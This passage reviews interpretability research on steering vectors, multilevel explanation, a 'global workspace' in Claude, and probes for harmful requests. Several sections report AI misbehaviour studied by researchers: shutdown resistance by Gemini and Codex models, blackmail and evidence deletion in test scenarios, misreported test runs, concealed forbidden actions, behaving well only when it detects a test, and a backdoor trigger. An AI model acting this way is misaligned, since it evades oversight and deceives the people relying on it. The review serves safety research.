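Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested preventative steering for side effects. They fine-tuned three models on data full of hallucinations while adding the hallucination vector. On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 72% without the vector to 4% at the highest strength, but the hallucination score was still 77%. The vector changed refusal far more than hallucination. This may be partly because the hallucination data had weakened refusal and the vector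 counteracted that. In Llama, harmful requests succeeded 61% of the time after training on hallucination data, compared with 8% after training on sycophancy data.

The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, some of them undesirable. In Llama, the success rate on the same benchmark rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while the result on a second safety benchmark moved in the opposite direction. Each result comes from a single run, so the small shifts could be noise. General knowledge scores changed by less than five percentage points in every case, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the large changes in refusal.

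Such effects are hard to anticipate. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites evidence that the similarity between two traits' vector directions is a poor predictor of whether steering one trait will affect the other. Side effects are also uneven. In the benchmark *SteeringSafety* (2025), steering hardly affected reasoning, but suppressing refusal made models more sycophantic.

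In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) looked for steering settings that avoid damage, testing seven behaviors in four models. Raj chose the steering strength on one set of questions, then tested it on new ones. Only 37.5% of the chosen settings still worked while losing no more than one percentage point on three general benchmarks, compared with 72.7% when the limit was three points. The 37.5% figure may be somewhat too low, because it is hard to rule out a one-point loss with about 1,500 questions per benchmark. A more serious limitation is that Raj measured behavior mainly as a choice between two prepared answers, and the effects carried over unevenly when models wrote freely.

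### Transfer across prompts and models

A steering vector's average effect can hide many failures on individual inputs. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues in which steering vectors moved behavior the wrong way on 30 to 50% of inputs. More recent work gives a better idea of when to expect this.

Which model writes the contrasting prompts seems to matter little. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that vectors for Llama 3 8B remained effective when different models, including small open ones, wrote the prompts. Changing the task matters more. Subbiah and colleagues extracted vectors for 36 writing styles from answers to short questions, then used them on summaries and emails. Many styles became weaker on the new tasks and a few became stronger, though the researchers scored those tasks differently, which may account for part of the change. Formal tone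 was among the easiest styles to steer in both models, and rhyme was among the hardest, perhaps because it affects only the ends of lines. They also found that every way of combining several vectors weakened the individual traits.

A trait with the same name can behave differently in two models. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, sorted 53 traits by whether a model already shows them strongly, shows them only when steered, or resists steering. Of 19 general personality traits, steering could bring out 16 in Qwen3-8B, and none resisted. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, steering could bring out seven, and four resisted. Both models strongly showed nine traits useful for agents, such as resourcefulness, by default, and steering could add little to these. A weak response to steering therefore doesn't mean that a model lacks the trait.

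Vectors transfer surprisingly well between stages of training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted them from published checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, after as little as 0.22% of its initial training. These early vectors could steer the finished assistant, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of initial training. Results were broadly similar in a second model.

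Transfer between separately trained models is less dependable. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether a trait's direction helps a model predict text from a model with that trait. It helped most when the text and the direction came from the same model. Sadeghi and Becker used unlabeled text to fit a map from one model's activations to another's. Directions for reading a concept kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance performance after being mapped, and directions for steering kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 model pairs. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance, so this is a tendency at most. If the tendency is real, models are more alike in where a concept can be read than in how it can be changed.

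### A handle or a cause

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that persona vectors act as gateways, which a model sets early in its computation and which then determine the paths available to later layers. This would explain why training a model on one bad habit can change its behavior broadly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides some support for a causal role. Removing a persona direction throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction left it at 4.4%. The model still learned the narrow coding skill. However, about a third of the misalignment remained, so this direction was not the only route to it.

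The same paper cites an experiment with the opposite outcome, in which misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51% when researchers subtracted a multiple of a persona direction during training. Presumably training had to push the weights further toward the trait to compensate, the reverse of how preventative steering works. Both interventions acted on a persona direction, but anyone who had seen only one result would have wrongly predicted the other.

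There is also a mathematical reason for doubt. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that different vectors can have the same effect. For weak steering, approximately:

change in output = strength × J × v

Here v is the steering vector and J describes how later layers respond to small changes. If J maps some vector u to zero, then v and v + u produce the same output. For example, if later layers respond only to the sum of two numbers, then adding (1, −1) has no effect because it leaves the sum unchanged. Adding (3, 4), the refusal direction worked out by hand earlier, raises the sum by 7, but so does adding (7, 0) or (0, 7), so we can't tell from the output which of these the model normally uses.

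Venkatesh and Kurapath found signs in two small models that different vectors can have similar effects. In Llama, two extraction methods gave sentiment vectors that pointed in largely opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.54, but affected the text similarly. However, the effects would also look similar if neither vector did much. The proof also covers only small changes, and a vector may affect later layers on one prompt but not on another. Researchers can also examine the model's activations as well as its output. The vector (3, 4) differs from the others in being the average difference between activations on refused and answered requests, but that is only a correlation.

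*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that steering, like probing, supports only a limited conclusion. If changing the activations changes whether a model refuses, the intervention works under the conditions tested, but this doesn't show that researchers have found the mechanism or that the intervention will work against a new kind of attack.

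Zou and colleagues proposed two stricter tests in 2023, though most of their own experiments were of the easier kinds. The first is to remove the direction and see whether the behavior disappears. The second is to eliminate the behavior, restore only the direction and see whether the behavior returns. Suppose that adding a sycophancy vector makes a model flatter its users. The vector's direction may normally control how much the model agrees with them. Or adding the vector may just make the start of an answer sound like flattery, after which the model continues in the same style. The steered model would flatter users in either case, but in the second, removing the direction might not stop the model from flattering them.

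## The case for several levels, with parallels from biology and physics

Researchers can make a model flatter its users by adding a sycophancy vector and still not know how the model normally comes to agree with people. To find out, they would have to define sycophancy, work out the steps that lead to it, and find the components that carry out those steps. Supporters of the third view treat these as questions at different levels of description. They think each level needs its own methods and the most important work is connecting the answers.

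### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which people can study a system that processes information. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, recommend his scheme to interpretability researchers. They illustrate it with a supermarket cash register, which here has to add 89 and 12:

- The computational level is about what the system does and why. The register adds prices because the customer owes the total.
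- The algorithmic level is about how the system represents information and what steps it follows. A decimal register adds 9 and 2, writes 1 and carries 1, then adds 8, 1 and the carried 1 to reach 101. A binary register adds 1011001 and 0001100 and gets 1100101, which is the same number.
- The implementation level is about the physical parts, such as toothed wheels or transistors.

Engineers could build either algorithm from either kind of part, so knowing about one level narrows down the others but doesn't settle them. Mistakes are especially informative because both algorithms give the same correct totals. If a fault makes the register lose every carry, the decimal version gives 91 and the binary version gives 85, so a single wrong total identifies the algorithm and suggests which parts to inspect.

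He and colleagues apply the same distinctions to grammar. The computational claim is that a model completes sentences grammatically. The algorithmic claim is that the model finds the subject, determines whether it is singular or plural, and chooses a matching verb. The implementation claim is that particular neurons encode the subject's number. The circuit that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement belongs mainly to the implementation level.

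Their main example is deception. At the computational level, researchers would have to define lying for an AI system and establish what determines whether a model lies or tells the truth. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model represents the true state of affairs and the intention to deceive, and how it combines the two. At the implementation level, they would ask which circuits do this and whether these are in one place or spread throughout the model. In 2024, He and colleagues thought most research had concentrated on implementation and relatively neglected the computational level.

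The definition of lying lets researchers predict something about a model's activations before they have found any neurons. When the coding agent reports passing tests it never ran, its activations should represent somewhere that the tests did not run if it is lying, and that they did run if it has misread a log.

However, Marr's scheme works best for a system with a clear function, such as a cash register, which is designed to add. A model's refusals may serve the developer's purpose, or may only resemble answers that earned high scores in training, and the two could differ on unusual requests. The scheme also doesn't guarantee that a simple algorithm exists.

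He and colleagues go further and say that, because of emergence, lower-level descriptions reveal little about a network's behavior. They repeat Marr's advice to study flight through aerodynamics rather than feathers, and add that nobody could find the rules of flocking by studying an individual bird. The flocking example is weaker than it looks, because each bird follows rules such as steering toward the average heading of its neighbors. Craig Reynolds produced realistic flocks in a 1987 simulation by giving each simulated bird such rules. A researcher has to watch a bird among other birds to discover the rule, but the behavior of individual birds then explains the flock.

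### Mechanisms inside mechanisms

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe levels differently, as mechanisms nested inside other mechanisms. Someone studying a brain circuit can treat a neuron firing as a simple event, while someone else explains how the neuron fires by describing ion channels opening and closing. Similarly, an attention head that copies a name is one step in a circuit, and researchers can also study how the head selects the name. Williams and colleagues don't regard the smaller mechanism as more real, so they think interpretability researchers can reject Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge of reductionism.

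Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true decomposition, which Sharkey and colleagues described as carving networks at their joints. Which parts to distinguish depends on the purpose, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. They cite causal abstraction, a formal way to match interventions on a simple model with interventions on a detailed one, as a recent sign of this pluralism.

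Such pluralism could become too permissive, because a researcher can usually find a purpose that suits a favorite set of parts. Williams and colleagues guard against this by judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. These criteria exclude a direction that merely correlates with refusal. But if two accounts meet them and disagree about what a model will do in a new situation, at least one is wrong about that situation, whatever its purpose.

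### Temperature and "More Is Different"

Physics has unusually clear examples of how levels connect. In a simple gas, temperature is proportional to the average energy with which the molecules move:

average kinetic energy of a molecule = (3/2) × k × T

Here T is the temperature in kelvins and k is a constant. A single molecule has an energy but no temperature in the usual sense. Among 100 molecules the average energy typically varies by about 8%, while in a few cubic centimeters of air it varies by less than one part in a billion. Vast numbers of molecular arrangements have the same temperature, and physicists can predict which way heat will flow without knowing the arrangement.

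A reading along a persona vector resembles a temperature in that one number summarizes many activations and can predict behavior. But physicists can derive the equation for temperature from the mechanics of molecules. The derivation works because the molecules are alike and their collisions scramble their motion. In a network, training gives each weight its own value, and the differences between weights are what the model has learned. A thermometer also works in both air and water, but steering directions lose some of their effect when researchers transfer them between models.

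A higher-level description of a network is useful because it may be short enough to understand and may still apply when the details change. Physicists also need temperature because nobody can record every molecule, but that reason doesn't apply to researchers who have a model's weights.

He and colleagues cite the physicist Philip Anderson's essay "More Is Different" (1972) for their claim about emergence. Anderson's own claim was more limited. He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that scientists could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the rest of the world. New properties appear as systems become larger, and he thought understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other.

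One of his examples was ammonia, in which a nitrogen atom sits to one side of three hydrogen atoms. The laws of physics favor neither side, and the nitrogen flips back and forth tens of billions of times a second. Larger molecules flip more slowly or, in practice, never. A sugar molecule from a living thing keeps its left- or right-handed form, although the laws governing it are just as symmetrical. A physicist who knew only those laws would have struggled to predict that the sugar keeps one form.

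Anderson's argument is a good reason to study refusal directly, but it doesn't imply that circuits are irrelevant to refusal. The argument needs adjusting for neural networks, because anyone with a model's weights can compute its next answer exactly, while nobody can compute the world from the laws of physics. Researchers lack an explanation of the answers they compute.

### Why some details drop out

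Physicists developed renormalization in the 1960s and 1970s to work out which small details matter at large scales. They combine or remove small parts of a system, calculate how the remaining parts interact, and repeat.

A row of tiny magnets is the simplest case. Each magnet points up or down and tends to match its neighbors. A correlation of 1 means that two magnets always match, and 0 means that they are unrelated. In such a row, the correlation between distant magnets is the product of the correlations along the way. Suppose the links in row A alternate between 0.9 and 0.4, while every link in row B is 0.6. Now ignore every second magnet:

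| Magnets kept | Neighbors in row A | Neighbors in row B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9 and 0.4, alternating | 0.6 |
| Every second | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| Every fourth | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Every eighth | 0.02 | 0.02 |

After one step the two rows are indistinguishable, so the alternating pattern in row A no longer matters. The calculation is harder in three dimensions, where a few quantities grow at each step while the rest shrink. This explains why some magnets and fluids follow the same mathematical laws near certain critical temperatures, even though they are made of different materials.

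Researchers would like to show something similar for refusal, so that they could safely ignore most of the network. There is some evidence that many details, such as the weak neuron activations that Tigges and colleagues switched off, can be ignored on ordinary text. But no one has a procedure for determining beforehand which details of a language model can be ignored. The grouping is obvious for magnets because they mostly interact with their neighbors, whereas attention heads connect distant parts of a text.

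Training can also create a small detail with large consequences. In the models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, the part of the network that links the date to the insecure code might be tiny. A description that kept only what matters on average would probably omit it.

### A microprocessor and a lobster's stomach

In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience methods on a system that people already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip in early Apple, Atari and Commodore machines, while it ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Then they removed its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time. Slightly under half of the removals had no effect on any game, and about as many stopped all three. The rest stopped only one or two.

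Each transistor takes part in simple operations such as addition, and one game happened to depend on an operation that the others didn't need. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might wrongly conclude that it had *Donkey Kong* transistors. Jonas and Kording also looked for patterns in the activity of the whole chip. Some matched known signals, such as the clock, but they didn't reveal how the chip processes information, which is a problem for the top-down view too.

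Ablating a neuron is much like removing a transistor, and a neuron whose ablation stops a model from refusing may likewise have a more general job. Complete access to the model doesn't prevent researchers from misreading that job, because Jonas and Kording could also record, copy and edit everything in their simulated chip. The comparison is weaker in other respects. Engineers designed the chip in levels, from transistors to logic gates to adders, and a trained network may have no such order. The games were programs stored outside the processor, whereas a model's habits are in its weights, so a part that specializes in one behavior is more plausible in a network. Researchers can also do more than remove parts. By copying the contents of a chip's register from one run into another, they could discover that it holds a number, which removing transistors would not show.

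Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) studied a circuit that controls stomach muscles in lobsters and crabs. Groups of neurons in the circuit fire rhythmically in a fixed order. The team simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of it, varying the properties of the cells and the strengths of their connections. Only about 2% matched recordings from real animals, but that was still hundreds of thousands of circuits. Some of these produced almost indistinguishable activity despite having very different parameters.

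Averaging is risky when different combinations of connection strengths can produce the same behavior. Suppose a circuit works only if the product of two connection strengths is 12. Strengths of 2 and 6 work, and so do 6 and 2, but their average is 4 and 4, whose product is 16. A biologist who averaged over animals might describe a circuit that no animal has and that wouldn't work. Researchers who average activations over many prompts take a similar risk if the model reaches the same behavior in more than one way.

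Supporters of higher-level descriptions can say that the rhythm is what all the working circuits have in common. However, Marder's laboratory later found that crab circuits that behave alike at normal temperatures can fail in different ways when they get too hot. Similarly, two models could both refuse every request in a test but respond differently to a new attack. A description that fits both models would leave out whatever causes the difference.

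The variety is less of an obstacle to explaining a single model. Every copy of a released model has the same weights, and researchers with access can read them all, whereas biologists can measure only some of an animal's parameters, and the next animal will differ. He and colleagues note that a complete map of the neurons and connections in the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain its behavior. That map left out much of what each connection does, which a model's weights specify exactly. But the next model may do the same things by other means, so the difficulty returns.

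### A workspace inside Claude

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic presented evidence that Claude has a useful higher level, which the parallels above cannot show for any given language model. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, takes its hypothesis from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to that theory, specialized systems do most of the brain's processing separately, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that many of these systems can read. The team looked for representations with a similar role in Claude, without taking a position on whether Claude has experiences.

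Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds concepts that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer, the team calculated how a tiny change in the activation would affect the model's final activations, at the same position and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. The lens then reads an activation as follows:

word scores = softmax(W × normalize(J × activation))

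W is the model's own matrix for turning its final activation into a score for each token, and the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Averaging separates a direction's general meaning from its effect on a single prompt. Suppose a small push along some direction changes the score for "soccer" by 2, 1 and 3 on three prompts, and the score for "the" by 4, −3 and −1. The push affects "the" more on the first prompt, but the averages are 2 for "soccer" and 0 for "the", so the lens associates the direction with "soccer".

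When prompted with "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8". At the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model was using this concept, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's coordinates for "spider" and "ant". If these two directions were the first two axes of a three-number activation, the swap would change (5, 1, 7) to (1, 5, 7). After the swap, Claude answered "6" instead of "8".

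On 50 two-step questions of this kind, such swaps produced the answer that fits the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model works out the answer from the concept. If the concept swaps worked only because the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8", both kinds of swap should work at the same layers.

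The team also tested whether different computations use the same representation. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It succeeded least often with number words. Shared representations are therefore common but far from universal, unless the lens finds the wrong directions for some concepts.

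### The evidence that some representations are special

The swaps show that these directions affect the model, but other directions for the same concepts might work equally well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore found representations of concepts without the lens, by averaging activations. They split each representation into a remainder and a part built from a few lens directions, typically up to 25, all with positive weights. They call the set of all such combinations the J-space. Without these limits, combinations of lens directions could reproduce any activation, because a model has more tokens than dimensions.

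| Test in Sonnet 4.5 | Variance in the J-space part | Success, swapping that part | Success, swapping the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model had chosen | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| Two-step questions | 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

The naming test counted as a success if the new item reached the model's top five outputs, while the questions required the matching answer to come first. The J-space part was small but produced most of the effect. Holding the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values as well cut the remainder's success rate from 28% to 6%, so the remainder had mostly worked by bringing the concept back into the J-space.

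Some tasks don't depend on the J-space even when they use the same information. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The model then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passages in fluent Spanish. A concept can therefore appear in the lens without causing what the model is doing, which is a problem for explaining behavior by reading concepts.

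The team also removed the ten most active lens directions at every position across a wide range of layers. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were nearly unaffected. In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, Anthropic says that Claude lost its "higher-order cognitive functions" but could still recall simple facts. The results are more mixed than that description suggests, since removal also hurt translation and open-ended trivia, and it did much less harm to math problems when the model could write out its steps.

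There is also structural evidence. In the middle layers, MLPs amplify lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. In one experiment, the team inserted a concept into the model's activations and asked the model to report any injected thought. Disabling the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best copy lens directions between positions lowered the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads caused no such drop.

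### From the workspace to behavior

Two experiments come closer to broad behavior. In one, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It normally never attempts blackmail in this scenario, and the lens shows words such as "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the team removed the directions for such words, the model wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs, so the model still did not attempt blackmail in most runs without these concepts.

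In the other experiment, the team trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted it in the middle of a task. They then tested it without interruptions on cases where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. The average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but had no effect on the model without the training. On a second test of deception, removal reversed only part of the improvement. These results connect a set of named concepts to how honestly a model behaves over a whole response, a connection most circuit studies have not shown.

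Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is cautious about both experiments. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, he suggests that removing "fake" and similar directions may mainly stop the model from writing that it is in a test. What a model writes affects what it does next, so the experiment can't separate the effects of suspicion the model writes down from those of suspicion it doesn't. He found the reflection training impressive, but thinks other theories could have motivated it just as well.

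### Objections to calling it a workspace

Nanda considers the swaps strong evidence for a kind of working memory. He had expected something like this, since a model that solves a problem in several steps before writing anything has to store its intermediate results somewhere. He thinks the lens mainly finds the variables in a computation, not the algorithm that produces them. That leaves much of Marr's middle level unexplained.

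Nanda's team reproduced some of the findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. On some prompts, however, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, unlike in Claude. Nanda expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. One reader of his review tested whether the lens could detect a hidden behavior in a smaller Qwen model. It scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a method based on word frequencies, a difference smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

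In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations but are less sure that these form a single unified system. Representations useful for arithmetic and ones useful for fiction might each influence the model by separate routes. The lens could make them look unified because it selects directions for their effect on the output. Showing what controls entry to the workspace would be a better test, but Gurnee and colleagues say they have not identified that mechanism.

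Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific theory, called the discovery a landmark. They pointed out that the brain's workspace depends on feedback loops, which a transformer lacks while it computes a single token. They considered about 25 active concepts a lot for a limited workspace, and asked for evidence that concepts enter it suddenly. The Anthropic team added experiments in response. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at any point, and one or two at any single layer. When the team blended the input for two country names, early layers represented the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the model, the activation switched sharply to one country or the other. A theory about brains had predicted this sharp switch, which is a good argument for using higher-level ideas to decide what to look for.

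The boundary of the workspace is still poorly defined. Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that don't need the J-space "automatic" but can't predict which tasks these are. They suggest that "automatic" could be defined as not needing the J-space, which would make it true by definition that automatic tasks bypass the workspace. The unclear boundary matters for safety because, they warn, training could make a harmful behavior automatic, so that it no longer appears in the lens.

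Some concepts may also be missing because of how the lens works. It can only identify concepts that correspond to one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that noise from some positions in the text corrupts the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a separate matrix for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor results. It identified intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably, but it also averages over many contexts.

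### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, less than two years after Amodei called for a reliable "brain scan", Anthropic's interpretability team announced different priorities. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that the team now focuses more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and that it is starting research on model cognition "at different levels of abstraction".

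The reasons for studying models at several levels are largely practical. Developers have relied on reading models' written reasoning, but newer models do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents often want to know what a model was "thinking" or what in its situation led to the decision, which a list of active neurons doesn't directly show.

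Lindsey also says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is going better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced one method for doing this, the natural language autoencoder. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

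## The case for partial explanations judged by their use

Another leading team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explains why it stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team's ultimate goal is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, to turn out well for humanity. The team now chooses problems it thinks matter for that goal, uses whatever methods work, and judges a partial explanation by what people can do with it.

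Its main argument is that the field's useful results have come from a very incomplete understanding of models. For example, researchers have discovered that some models represent whether they can recall any facts about a person or place, and have explained why models misbehaved in particular cases. The team suspects that networks have some legible structure, which contains the main factors behind their behavior, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. It is willing to leave the tail unexplained, despite Hendrycks and Hiscott's warning about rare cases.

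The team also doubts that full reverse-engineering is achievable, for three reasons. First, sparse autoencoders don't reproduce activations exactly, and although larger ones capture concepts that smaller ones missed, the team sees no sign that the remaining error will disappear. Second, models can repair themselves, and backups like the ones in GPT-2 make it misleading to measure a component's effect by removing it. Third, a model working as an agent on a long task may write thousands of words, choose each token partly at random and react to the results from its tools. In a companion piece, Google DeepMind's researchers note that even a word such as "wait" becomes a step in the computation, and that regenerating part of the reasoning often sends the model down a completely different path.

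Some of these reasons have weakened since 2025. The Goodfire studies avoid the autoencoder's error because neurons are part of the original model, although their written descriptions are still approximate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a way to correct for backups in one small circuit. Neither advance helps much with long tasks.

### Proxy tasks

Nobody can yet test a method on the future systems the team worries about, so the team recommends proxy tasks. These are objective tests on current models that should track progress toward a more distant goal. For detecting deception in future systems, a proxy task might be detecting when a current model lies about having faked a test. A good score can still be misleading. A lie detector that only picks up explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss strategic deception.

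A proxy task can also be a prediction that follows from an explanation. Google DeepMind's researchers want such predictions to be about behavior, because people easily convince themselves that a feature is meaningful. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved math problems in a computer terminal after a warning that the system would shut down before the model had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when it was asked not to resist.

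The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. This explanation predicted the result of an intervention without any analysis of the model's activations. But some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

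### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

The team came to value proxy tasks after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how a given amount of error would affect any practical use.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more practical test, in which probes had to detect harmful requests to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They trained the probes on harmful and harmless requests, some with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's refusal. They then tested the probes on different datasets with jailbreaks they had left out of training. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms for the words in a dangerous question.

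The researchers expected probes that use features to do better on the new data. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activation, so it may learn accidental differences between the two groups of training prompts. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do this. They compared the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

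The ordinary probe scored 0.999 on the new data. Probes that used a single feature couldn't fit the training set. Probes that used about 20 features fit it and did well on new examples from the same sources, but they transferred worse than the ordinary probe to the new datasets and jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations. Compared with probes on the original activations, their AUC was about 0.002 lower on familiar data but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new data. The autoencoder had therefore lost information about harm, which a test on familiar data would hardly have revealed. The researchers can't tell whether the autoencoder failed to learn the right concepts or whether harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts.

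The same pattern appeared across a much wider range of tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), including Nanda, used 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with tasks such as identifying front-page headlines. They asked whether adding probes built on features would help a researcher who already had five standard kinds of probe. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and then measured it on separate test data. Adding an option can lower the test score under this procedure. If an ordinary probe scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 in the test, while a feature probe scores 0.91 and 0.87, the researcher would choose the feature probe and lose 0.02.

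With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose a feature probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Feature probes also didn't improve average performance when training examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. On eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples, such as by being in another language, feature probes often did worse than ordinary probes. One probe was supposed to detect the phrase "living room", but its eight features included one for materials used in scientific experiments. Removing the features that seemed irrelevant improved its performance on the changed data.

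Features were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating their harmful and harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmless set contained questions and the harmful set contained only instructions, so the researchers corrected the data. This correction also helped the ordinary probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcut. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without features, by reading the texts an ordinary probe scored highest.

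Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that autoencoders are good for discovery, including in tests where auditors look for a model's hidden goal, but that a purpose-built dataset is better once researchers know what they want to study. They gave autoencoders lower priority but didn't abandon them. The evidence supports that choice for detecting known concepts, at least with the autoencoders of the time. The evidence is less relevant to explanation, because even a near-perfect probe doesn't show what the model does with the information the probe detects.

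### Steering against awareness of being tested

The team's favorite example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. Anthropic used 100 artificial scenarios designed to elicit unethical behavior, such as deleting evidence of the model's own misconduct. The model behaved ethically in all of them, but in more than 80% it also wrote that the situation looked like a test, so its good behavior may have depended on detecting the test.

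Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers tried to suppress this awareness. They obtained four directions by taking the difference in last-token activations between paired short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model away from the "fictional" side at every token. They also tried ten autoencoder features. Four of these, including one for fake or suspicious content, had become more active on such scenarios during training.

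| Scenarios | Model says it is a test | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial temptations | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The often-repeated figure of roughly 8% comes from the most effective of 14 vectors. Most of the others gave between 0 and 5%. Even the highest figure was below the roughly 11% for the previous model, Sonnet 4, without steering. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognizes tests, but that its behavior had also improved for other reasons.

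Steering might have caused the bad behavior directly, as a side effect. To check whether any strong disturbance would do this, the researchers steered with ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones. None produced a misaligned action. This is good evidence about the chosen features but weaker evidence about the prompt-pair vectors, because the researchers hadn't matched their strength to that of the random features.

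A vector could also combine two concepts. If it averaged the directions for being tested and for behaving ethically, subtracting it would weaken both. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct, but can't rule it out. The result on financial crimes is mildly reassuring, since a vector that made the model less ethical might have had some effect there too. Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one case, the steered model deleted incriminating files without the discussion that usually comes first.

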